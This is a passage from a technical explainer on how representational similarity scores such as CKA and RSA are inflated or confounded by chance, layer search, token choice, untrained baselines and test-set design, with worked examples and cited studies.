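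Chance also inflates the score of layers that really are alike. If two layers would have a CKA of c with unlimited sentences, the same calculation gives about (d + nc) / (d + n) with n sentences. For c = 0.25 and a thousand sentences, that is 0.85. With the same width and number of sentences, a comparison of a model before and after training could hardly score below 0.80, even if training had rearranged the layer completely. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of sentences, the score tends to 1 as the vectors get longer, whatever c is.

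Real activations usually have a lower chance level, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. The *participation ratio* r is a common estimate of the number of these directions. It is the square of the summed variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, r is m. For the layer (3t, c), with variances of 9 and 1, r is 1.2. When r_X and r_Y are computed from the same n sentences, the average of uncorrected linear CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly √(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1).

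*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) reports participation ratios for 25 small language models with vectors of 768 numbers, measured on 243 English sentences. If those numbers were independent and normally distributed, the chance level would be 0.76. But the models trained on English children's stories had participation ratios of up to about 26, which gives a chance level of 0.11, and those trained on machine code had ratios of two or three, which gives about 0.01. A researcher therefore can't work out the chance level from a model's width alone.

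Chance inflates the score less when a layer is compared with concept labels, because the labels form a single column with a participation ratio of 1. Even if the layer's 4,096 columns were independent normal numbers, the chance level with a thousand sentences would be only about 0.03.

Other measures have different chance levels. For neighbour overlap, chance is k / (n − 1), since each of a sentence's k neighbours in X has that probability of being among its k neighbours in Y. With k = 10 and a thousand sentences, this is 0.01, regardless of layer width. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA also stayed near zero for unrelated data, while Procrustes similarity rose with width, as CKA does. The average canonical correlation peaked when the width was about equal to the number of inputs.

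### Removing the diagonal

*Debiased CKA* removes the part of the score that comes from the diagonals. It sets the diagonal entries of both tables to zero, recentres the remaining entries so that each row and column sums to zero, and takes the cosine as before. The score can range from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated layers.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and columns with other random tables of between 10 and 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose as columns were added, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Uncorrected CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, even after they shuffled which recording went with which picture, so the rise alone does not show that later layers are more brain-like. With magnetic recordings,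 the shuffled scores were as high as the real ones. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data, slightly positive for the real brain scans, and showed no similarity for the real magnetic recordings.

Noise can have the same effect in language models. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared a language model's representations of captions with an image network's representations of the matching pictures. Adding random noise to the language model's vectors, or shuffling which picture went with which caption, raised uncorrected CKA, although neither could have made the two models more alike. The formula for the chance level explains the effect of noise, which spreads variance over more directions and so raises the participation ratio. Under debiased CKA, adding noise left the score about the same when the pairs were shuffled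 and lowered it when the pairs were correct.

This correction should be routine, but debiased CKA still weights directions by their variance. So on a thousand sentences of the four kinds in the earlier example, it would miss the loss of politeness just as uncorrected CKA does.

### Searching for the best layer

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and many studies compute the score for every pair and report only the highest. The highest of many scores tends to be above average even if no two layers are related. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers have mean μ and typical spread σ. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

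μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers resemble one another, which in practice makes the inflation smaller.

The square root of the logarithm grows slowly, from 2.63 for 32 × 32 pairs to 2.96 for 80 × 80, an increase of only 12%. For a single pair chosen in advance it is zero, so most of the inflation comes from searching at all, and the depth of the models adds little. Deeper models also tend to have longer vectors, which raises μ for uncorrected CKA, so both effects can distort a comparison of large and small models.

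For some measures the inflation is too small to matter much. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, neighbour overlap between unrelated layers has a spread of about 0.001, if the inputs contribute roughly independently. Searching 6,400 layer pairs for the highest overlap would then raise the chance level from 0.010 to about 0.013. Wang and colleagues found an overlap of 0.15 between captions and pictures at a fixed layer, far above that level.

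### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each sentence in X is paired with a random sentence in Y, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
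4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

After calibration, a perfect score stays at 1, and unrelated layers score above zero at most 5% of the time. The earlier pair of layers had a CKA of 0.25 on unlimited sentences but 0.85 on a thousand. The shuffled scores would all be very close to 0.80, so the calibrated score would be about (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which matches the CKA on unlimited sentences.

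If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, the shuffled data have to go through the same search. For each shuffle, the analyst applies one random sentence order to every layer of the second model, recomputes the scores for all pairs and keeps the highest. The analyst then compares the observed maximum with these maxima. Using the same order for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the procedure doesn't overcorrect. In simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

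Calibration by shuffling assumes that any sentence could equally well have been paired with any other. If the sentences come in groups, such as ten from each story, the shuffle must keep each group together, for example by moving whole stories. Passing calibration shows only that some relationship exists. Two layers that both respond to sentence length will pass, so the choice of sentences still matters.

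### What was left of convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* claimed that models become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated its comparison of language and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, taking the highest score over layers for each of 204 pairs of models. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

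| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer pairs of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than chance, by both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the trend for CKA to rise with capability mostly disappeared. Linear CKA still had a correlation of 0.45 with capability, while debiased CKA showed no trend. Debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, so removing the diagonals had not been enough to remove the trend.

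The trend in neighbour overlap was almost unchanged after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are. To support the second part, they used a version of CKA that counts only very short distances and found that most pairs of models no longer scored above chance after calibration. They call the revised claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

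This result is good evidence that large models group inputs in some of the same ways, but not that they share any particular concept. It also shows that one can't rank models of different sizes by raw CKA, for instance to argue that larger models encode human concepts more deeply.

### Which layers to compare

When a researcher compares a model before and after training, each layer has an obvious counterpart. Different models may have different numbers of layers, so the researcher has to decide which layers to compare. A simple rule is to match them by relative depth, for example layer 8 of 32 with layer 20 of 80.

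*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides evidence for this rule. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and computed the neighbour overlap for every pair of layers in every pair of models. Scores were generally highest between layers at similar relative depths. Layers at different depths of the same model had less in common. The models seem to go through a similar sequence of arrangements, spread over however many layers each model has.

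In one of their examples, a web article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the article's ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the first match is between layers 31% and 48% of the way through their models. Relative depth is therefore only a rough guide to which layers match, and a researcher who uses it could reasonably check a few layers on either side, provided the calibration includes that search.

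A high score at matching layers may only mean that both models respond to the same surface feature of the text. At the earlier layers, many of the climbing article's neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and Wolfram and Schein suspect that both layers were responding mainly to that. They found no such feature at the later layers, though one may exist.

Middle layers often represent the meaning of a prompt better than the first or last ones. For prompt tokens, Wang and colleagues found that a language model's representations of captions matched an image network's representations of pictures best at intermediate layers, as several earlier studies had found. A plausible reason is that early layers mostly represent individual words, while the last ones prepare the choice of the next token. However, late layers matched well for tokens that the model generated itself,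 and Wang and colleagues don't explain this difference.

Middle layers also reflect what a model was trained on more than the first layer does. In Parra's experiment, models trained on English stories resembled each other more than they resembled models trained on computer code. The difference in CKA was 0.06 after the first of the twelve layers but averaged 0.39 from the fifth onwards. A researcher looking only at the first layer would have concluded that the training text made almost no difference.

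Studies that report only the best layer hide this variation, and the best layer can be misleading even when chance plays no part. Parra also tested how well each model's representations predicted the brain activity of people reading sentences. On one set of sentences, the advantage of English over code was 0.079 at the best layer and 0.053 on average over all twelve, so reporting only the best layer would have made the advantage look about 50% larger. Parra had chosen the average as the main result before seeing the scores.

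For questions about depth, the maximum score over layers can hide a change completely, not just understate it. If training a model to unlearn some fact changes only its last ten layers, the highest CKA over layers is exactly 1, because the earlier layers are identical before and after training. An average would show that something had changed but not where. Reporting the score at every layer is much more informative.

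### Which token to use

Researchers often use the average over all tokens instead of the last token's vector. Wolfram and Schein used the last token, whereas Gröger and colleagues averaged over tokens in the language models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The choice of tokens can change the score a lot. Wang and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described in a caption, and let it write 128 tokens in reply. They used debiased CKA to compare its final layer with an image network's representations of 1,024 pictures. The average over the generated tokens scored 0.41, while the best single generated token scored 0.29. The average over the prompt's tokens scored only 0.18, although the prompt contained the whole caption.

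Averaging over the generated tokens raised the score, but averaging over the prompt did only about as well as the best single tokens near its end. This is probably because the vectors for early prompt tokens contain no information about the words that follow, so they dilute the average. The vectors for generated tokens can all draw on the full caption, and different parts of the reply seem to represent different aspects of the scene. To check that averaging doesn't raise the score by itself, Wang and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which caption, and the advantage disappeared.

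A single token's score also depends on what the model is doing at that point. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, scores were lower during a generic opening and higher once the model began to recall facts about the scene. Inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply raised the score sharply, although the phrase contains no information about the scene. Two versions of a model that differ only in how long they take to start recalling facts could therefore appear to represent a scene differently at the same token position.

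Averaging over tokens can hide a concept that is strongly represented at only one token. Suppose a model represents politeness at only one of a sentence's ten tokens, with a value of +1 at "please" in polite sentences and −1 at the same position in blunt ones. Averaging over the ten tokens shrinks these values to +0.1 and −0.1, so the variance due to politeness falls to a hundredth of what it was at that token. A topic that affects all ten tokens in the same way keeps its full variance, so politeness becomes much less prominent relative to topic even though the model hasn't changed. Using only the last token would miss politeness entirely if the model hadn't carried it forward. It makes sense to choose the token based on where the model would need the concept, and to report results for at least one alternative.

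### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few of the thousands of numbers in each vector are far larger than the rest. Centring removes such a number if it is the same for every sentence, leaving CKA unaffected, but if it varies between sentences it can dominate the score.

Suppose two layers have vectors of 4,096 numbers. One number has a standard deviation of 100 and is identical in both layers, while the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1 and are completely unrelated. The shared number accounts for 71% of the variance in each layer. But CKA weights each match by the product of the two variances, so with unlimited sentences the score would be 100⁴ / (100⁴ + 4,095), or more than 0.9999. Debiasing wouldn't lower this score, because the similarity in that one number is real.

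A low participation ratio is a warning sign that a high CKA may reflect only a few simple distinctions between inputs. When Parra's models trained on machine code were given English text, their representations varied along only two or three directions. Yet code models with different random starting points had a CKA of 0.86 with one another, almost as high as the 0.90 among models trained on English stories, whose representations varied along about 26 directions at most. The similarity among the code models may reflect little more than one or two very simple distinctions between the sentences.

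There are several ways to limit the influence of large values, but each changes what the score measures. Wang and colleagues cap every value at the 95th percentile of absolute values and then scale each vector to length 1. Another method is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but the score then depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the vectors can change it. Parra removed the leading principal components before using RSA to compare models with brain activity, and found that the models trained on English still scored higher than the others on the main set of sentences.

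Removing the largest directions is a good way to check whether they explain a result, but it is a poor default for measuring prominence because it can remove the concept being studied. With the earlier sample of English and Japanese sums, for example, it might remove the language difference a researcher wanted to measure. Reporting the score with and without the largest directions shows how much the score depends on them.

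### Untrained networks

Even after these corrections, a high score may not reflect anything the model has learned. A network with random weights receives the same tokens in the same order as a trained one, and it tends to give similar vectors to sentences that share many words. Two untrained networks can therefore arrange sentences in similar ways.

Parra compared models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers that OpenAI released in 2019. Five models were trained on each of five kinds of text, from different random starting points. The average CKA between models of the same kind, over the last eight layers, was as follows:

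| Training text | CKA between models of the same kind |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |
| Assembly code | 0.69 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| C functions | 0.81 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| English stories | 0.90 |

A CKA of 0.69 between independently trained models is not strong evidence that they learned the same things from assembly code, because untrained networks scored 0.67. The untrained figure comes from a single pair of random networks, which makes small differences from it hard to interpret.

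Shuffling would not have revealed this. The untrained networks had participation ratios of roughly 60 to 80 on the 243 sentences, so their average uncorrected CKA after shuffling would be only about 0.3. The rest of the 0.67 comes from structure in the sentences, which shuffling destroys. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks, but those inputs were random numbers, with no shared words or topics for the networks to preserve.

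The untrained baseline also matters when models are compared with human brain activity. On 1,000 short sentences, Parra's untrained models predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.274, those trained on code with 0.266 and those trained on English with 0.325. Training on code therefore added nothing, although the code models' score alone would suggest that learning to program produces brain-like representations of language. The advantage of English over code was statistically significant, but its advantage over random weights was not after correction for the number of tests, because Parra had only three untrained models. Untrained networks take little compute to produce, so a study of how deeply a model has learned a concept could easily include a dozen of them.

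## How the choice of test sentences changes the score

Two untrained networks can score highly because they receive the same sentences. A different set of sentences would give a different score, and this is also true of trained networks. In the four-sentence example, the layer (3t, c) had a CKA of 0.11 with the politeness labels. If we keep the same network but use only test sentences about cooking, the topic t is constant and centring removes it. The layer becomes (0, c), and its CKA with the labels is 1. With politeness still split evenly within each topic, the score is 0.29 if 90% of the sentences are about cooking and 0.94 if 99% are.

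A similarity score therefore describes a model on a particular set of inputs. Politeness organises this layer when the inputs are all kitchen requests, but not when they are a mixture of kitchen and travel requests.

The choice of test inputs can also change the score when comparing two networks. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) analyse a network with four units that encodes a compass direction. Each unit has a preferred direction and outputs the cosine of the angle between that direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. Suppose one network's units prefer north, east, south and west, and another's prefer the four diagonals. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either network. If the test inputs are north, east, south and west, linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82.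 If we turn all four test inputs clockwise by 22.5 degrees, each lies midway between a preferred direction of one network and a preferred direction of the other. The two tables of inner products are then identical, so CKA is 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that the choice of test inputs can mask or exaggerate such a difference.

### Similarity among the inputs

Similarities among the test sentences, such as shared words, appear in a network's table of inner products even before the network is trained, so two networks' tables can resemble each other for that reason alone.

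Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random image networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. When they compared the two networks' first layers on 20 photographs, CKA was 0.99. A trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images scored only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common than the random pair. With so few images, some of the 0.99 could also come from the chance inflation that affects uncorrected CKA.

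Their correction uses a third table, K⁰, which holds the similarities among the inputs themselves. For each network's table K, one finds the multiple of K⁰ that fits K best and subtracts it:

K′ = K − αK⁰, where α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

Here ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying tables A and B entry by entry and adding up the results. One then computes CKA or RSA from the two networks' corrected tables. For CKA, one first removes any negative eigenvalues from K′, because a table of inner products can't have them. After this correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

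Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify networks with related training. They compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, and counted how many pairs scored above the range for pairs of random networks. In the fourth of the networks' eight blocks of layers, all of the trained pairs did so with corrected CKA, compared with either none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% did so with either version.

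One test with text used copies of a multilingual language model, each trained on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. A copy was expected to move further from the original model if its language was less like English. The rank correlation with the similarity of the languages was −0.36 for ordinary CKA, compared with 0.92 for corrected CKA. This improvement is large but based on only four languages. In a test with image networks, the correction barely changed how well CKA predicted which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted images, raising the correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

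The formula assumes that input similarity adds proportionally to a network's table. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in deeper layers, which would explain why the correction mostly helps in shallow ones. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead, which helped in deep blocks but discards what all the earlier layers contributed.

In language, the correction can also remove the concept itself, because the words that make two sentences similar may also express the concept. In the four-sentence example, let T be the table of inner products for topic alone and C the table for politeness alone. The layer's table is K = 9T + C. If K⁰ is T, then α is 9, the correction leaves exactly C, and CKA with the politeness labels rises from 0.11 to 1. But polite sentences also share words, such as "please". If K⁰ is 2T + C, then α is 3.8 and the corrected table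 is 1.4T − 2.8C. Removing the negative eigenvalue then removes politeness, and CKA with the labels falls to 0 even though the layer encodes politeness perfectly.

Null calibration doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling the pairs destroys the match in input similarity along with every other match.

### Different properties, same arrangement

Two networks can respond to entirely different properties of the inputs and still arrange those inputs in the same way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a *mimic effect*. In one of its examples, one system registers only how glossy objects are and another registers only their shape. If the glossy objects in the test set also have similar shapes, as balloons and light bulbs do, the two systems will have similar distance tables.

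Dujmović and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They trained an image network on unaltered photographs from ten categories and measured how far apart it placed the categories. They then added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position that indicated its category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated with the first network's distances between categories. A second network trained on these altered photographs learned to classify them by the pixel alone. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it.

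The RSA score between the two networks was close to that between two normally trained networks when the photographs included the pixel, and low when they didn't. When Dujmović and colleagues chose pixel positions whose distances were unrelated to the first network's distances between categories, the score was much lower even with the pixel present. They call this dependence on the test set a *modulation effect*.

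They repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque visual cortex in place of the first network. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' distance table as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

Nobody arranges pixels like this in a real data set, so in their last experiment Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixels without using any brain data. They grouped the pixels for animate categories together, away from those for inanimate ones, and within the animate group they clustered the pixels for faces apart from those for bodies. The resulting network matched human brain recordings as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. Real categories form similar hierarchies, so cats tend to resemble dogs more than ships in colour, texture and shape, and any one of these could produce a high score. Dujmović and colleagues say this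 makes the effect plausible in published studies but doesn't show that it occurred in any of them.

The pattern of similarities between representations changes with the test set. Dujmović and colleagues point this out in discussing *holism*, the philosophical position that a representation simply is its pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same pattern represent the inputs in the same way by definition. Holism would also be of little help with questions about depth. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned politeness needs to know more than that it has learned something that happens to sort these sentences in the same way.

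Comparisons with concept labels can have the same problem. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of cooking and travel requests, and 90% of the cooking requests are polite while 90% of the travel requests are blunt. The layer (3t, 0), which doesn't encode politeness, has a CKA of 0.64 with the politeness labels. The layer (3t, c), which does encode it, scores 0.70. On a balanced set the scores were 0 and 0.11, so the correlation between topic and politeness has raised both scores greatly and left little difference between them.

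### Categories and individual items

A varied test set can make a similarity score insensitive to most of what two models represent. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 representational alignment competition at ICLR, separates agreement about categories from agreement about individual items. When the inputs span many categories, agreement about categories dominates CKA, so the score mostly reflects that both models can tell dogs from cars, which any competent image classifier can do.

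Suppose one layer is (3t, c), where t is topic and c is politeness, and another is (3t, d), where d is an unrelated property such as whether the sentence mentions a colour. On a set of sentences that balances all three properties, CKA between the layers is 81/82, or 0.99. If we keep only the cooking sentences, the layers become (0, c) and (0, d), and CKA is 0. Both scores are correct, but a researcher who saw only the first might conclude that the two layers had the same content.

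The competition entry did the equivalent with image models by testing them only on dog breeds. This exposed disagreements between architectures that the broad test set had hidden. On the broad set, the lowest-capacity models matched one another most closely. The entry attributes this to small models having room only for the category distinctions that the task requires. If so, two models can have a high CKA because they both represent so little.

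Narrowing the test set to sentences about dogs only moves the problem to a finer level, since two models could group dogs by breed in the same way but represent individual terriers differently. How narrow the set should be depends on the question. If a developer trains a model to forget one chemical synthesis and then compares it with the original on a broad sample of web text, a CKA of 0.99 shows that the model still separates broad topics such as sport and cookery. A test set of only chemistry questions would be far more sensitive to the effect of the training.

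### What else differs between the sentences

The four example sentences differ in more than politeness, a flaw that the calculations so far don't account for. Both polite sentences have six words, contain "could" and "please", and end in a question mark, while both blunt ones have three words. A network that only counted words would have a CKA of 1 with the politeness labels, as would one whose last-token vector recorded only the final punctuation mark.

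Most concepts that people want to study have correlates of this kind. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, address this problem for grammaticality. Earlier studies had found that word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge all affect the probability a language model assigns to a sentence, so a difference in probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is hard to interpret. Li and Kim instead looked for grammaticality in the last-layer representations of 25 models. They used probes rather than similarity scores, but their controls apply to both. Their probe is also unusually close to a measure of prominence, because its only direction is the difference between the average grammatical and the average ungrammatical representation.

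Many of Li and Kim's sentences come in pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They took the vector at the word where the error appears, at the word just before it and at the final punctuation mark. At the word before the error, neither sentence is ungrammatical yet, so a probe that succeeded there would have to be using something other than the error. On single data sets, the probes at that word scored within about three percentage points of probes trained on shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version by at least five points.

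They also tested whether the direction for grammaticality responded to other properties, using sentences that differ in truth, in plausibility, or in how easily they bring an image to mind. They conclude that these properties cannot fully explain the separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though they may explain part of it. They also conclude that the direction carries over to many other kinds of grammatical error and partly to other languages. A direction that is learned from one kind of error and also works on another is unlikely to depend on the particular words in the first set of sentences.

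Shared vocabulary affects the last token in particular. Li and Kim subtract from each vector the average of all vectors for the same token, so that the vectors for a question mark and a full stop don't differ merely because the symbols do. Applying this to the four politeness sentences would also remove the difference in politeness, since every polite sentence ends in a question mark and every blunt one in a full stop. The correction works only if each final token occurs with both labels.

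Sentence length can affect a representation because the last token of a longer sentence has a later position, and an average over tokens includes more words. If the test sentences vary widely in length, two models may therefore appear similar for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Using only sentences of equal length removes this effect, but it may also exclude much of the ordinary variation in how people express the concept.

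A *prompt template* is the fixed text that a researcher puts around each sentence, such as "Here is a request:". If every sentence has the same template, centring removes whatever constant amount it adds to the vectors. If half the sentences have one template and half another, the template acts like topic in the earlier examples and may account for most of the score. A template that mentions the concept causes a subtler problem. "Is this request polite?" could lead a model to work out how polite a sentence is when it otherwise wouldn't, and the score would then reflect the model's response to the question.

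*Topic* is often the hardest factor to control, because the way people collect examples tends to tie it to the concept. For instance, polite requests might come from customer-service records and blunt ones from an online game. The score would then largely measure the difference between customer service and gaming.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Even without these correlations, a test set can be too narrow to show how a model will behave on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by replacing part of a model with a simplified version and checking on which inputs the modified model still agreed with the original.

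Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets of 20 types, such as "([]{})". The model has to predict which closing bracket comes next, so it must find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. It finds this bracket in its second attention layer by comparing a *query* vector for the current position with a *key* vector for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues then kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most in the training data.

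With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing was familiar from training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The training strings were nested at most ten deep. With eight directions, the simplified model performed poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four directions contained everything the model needed.

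Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified version captures coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but loses finer ones that matter for unfamiliar strings. A feature may vary little because it is rare in the training data or hard to compute, but still be essential for generalising. CKA also gives most weight to the directions that vary most. So two models could have a high CKA on familiar inputs but differ in the features that determine how they handle new ones, which would make the score a poor guide to generality.

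The results for models trained on computer code were more mixed. These models learned from functions written in Java, and their simplified versions were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gaps occurred when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head, a component that copies earlier text, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. There was no noticeable gap on Java functions that were more deeply nested than those in training. All the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown. They also measured agreement between predictions, so their results are relevant to similarity scores only through the shared emphasis on high-variance directions.

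### Designing a better test set

*Matched pairs* are the most direct remedy. The researcher writes each sentence in two versions that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, as in Li and Kim's example with "like" and "likes". Every topic then occurs equally often with each label, so topic doesn't correlate with the concept. However, topic can still dominate the score. The four politeness sentences already form two matched pairs, yet the layer's CKA with the labels was only 0.11. Comparing the differences within pairs removes whatever the two versions share, but not what changes along with the concept, such as the extra words in every polite request.

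A *crossed design* includes every combination of the concept with the properties that might be confused with it. The politeness set crosses politeness with topic but not with length. We could cross it with length too by adding "Flour, please", which is short and polite, and "Pass me that bag of flour right now", which is long and blunt. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, by Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, uses about 7,700 artificial sentences that cross two properties of relative clauses: whether the clause interrupts the main sentence or comes at its edge, and whether the noun it describes is the clause's subject, as in "the dog that chased the cat", or its object, as in "the dog that the cat chased". The set keeps correlations low among twelve linguistic features in total. Crossing twelve two-valued features completely would take 4,096 combinations, so a researcher can fully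 cross only a few and has to hope that the others don't matter. The resulting sentences may also be unlike those the model normally encounters. For this reason, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends using both naturalistic and controlled inputs. It also recommends testing on held-out categories.

A third approach leaves the sentences as they are and puts *competing similarity tables into one regression*. Jalouzot and colleagues record, for every pair of sentences, on which of the features the two differ. They then predict the distance between the two sentences' representations as

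√(dᵀWd),

where d lists the differences and W is a table of weights, chosen so that the predicted and actual distances have the highest possible rank correlation. To measure how important a feature is, they shuffle its distances and see how far the correlation falls on held-out sentences. In the four-sentence example, two sentences lie √(36a + 4b) apart, where a is 1 if their topics differ and b is 1 if their politeness differs. The method can therefore fit both properties at once and detect politeness, although RSA with the politeness labels alone gave 0.

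The fit uses only ranks, however, so weights of 2 and 1 would do as well here as 36 and 4. It shows that topic matters more than politeness in this layer, but not by how much. If length were a third feature, the method couldn't separate it from politeness, because the two coincide in every sentence. The regression also covers only the features that the researcher chose to include. In the 43 language models that Jalouzot and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.2 in shallow and deep layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones. The twelve features leave much of the arrangement unexplained even in the middle layers. Dujmović and colleagues raise this objection more generally in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*. They know of no statistical method that completely removes confounds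 the researcher hasn't identified, so they call for experiments that manipulate the images themselves.

*Repeating the analysis on a second distribution* can reveal confounds that nobody has listed, provided that they are absent from the second set. If politeness appears to organise a layer's representations of customer-service messages, one can check whether it also organises those of letters between friends. But polite sentences may be longer in both sets, and then the result would repeat because of length. Success on one new distribution also doesn't guarantee success on another. In one experiment, Friedman and colleagues simplified the bracket model by making it attend to a single earlier position. The simplified model matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

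A change in the score on the second set is also ambiguous. The score of the layer (3t, c) rises from 0.11 to 1 without the travel sentences, although the layer treats politeness the same way on both sets. Scoring both sets with a network known to lack the concept helps to show whether the change depends on a signal for the concept. The network (3t, 0) scores 0 against the politeness labels on the mixed set, and its vectors are identical for all the cooking sentences. The rise to 1 must therefore come from a signal that only the first network has, either for politeness or for something that coincides with it.

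## Tests on networks and benchmarks where the right answer is known

Researchers can also train networks on features they choose, so they know what a network has learned before they compute any score. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) did this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* to test whether features that matter equally to a network's outputs also take up equal shares of its representations.

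### An easy feature and a hard one

Their simplest networks received 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and had two outputs. The easy output was the value of one input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so changing any one of those four changed the answer. The other 27 inputs were irrelevant. By the end of training, the networks got both outputs right on every test example.

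Lampinen and colleagues measured how prominent each feature is in the penultimate layer, just before the outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of this layer's numbers, so the two features have the same role there. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

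The networks nevertheless used the hard feature. In one trained network, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the representations of examples with and without each feature. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of the difference for the hard feature reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test example. Its answers about the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Adding or subtracting multiples of the difference for the easy feature likewise affected only the answers about that feature.

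A smaller change reversed the hard answers because the two values of the hard feature lie closer together. So if resistance to change includes resistance to disturbances in a model's activations, prominence may partly indicate it. Lampinen and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it.

A feature's prominence was also a poor guide to how well the networks had learned it. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one. A researcher comparing two stages of training might mistake this growth for further learning of the easy feature.

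### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

Networks learn the easy feature first, which partly explains the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

The other part is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that leave different traces in its representations. The simplest case is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs X and Y is 1. One network might first compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", and then subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and add them up. Their hidden layers would be:

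| X, Y | XOR | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

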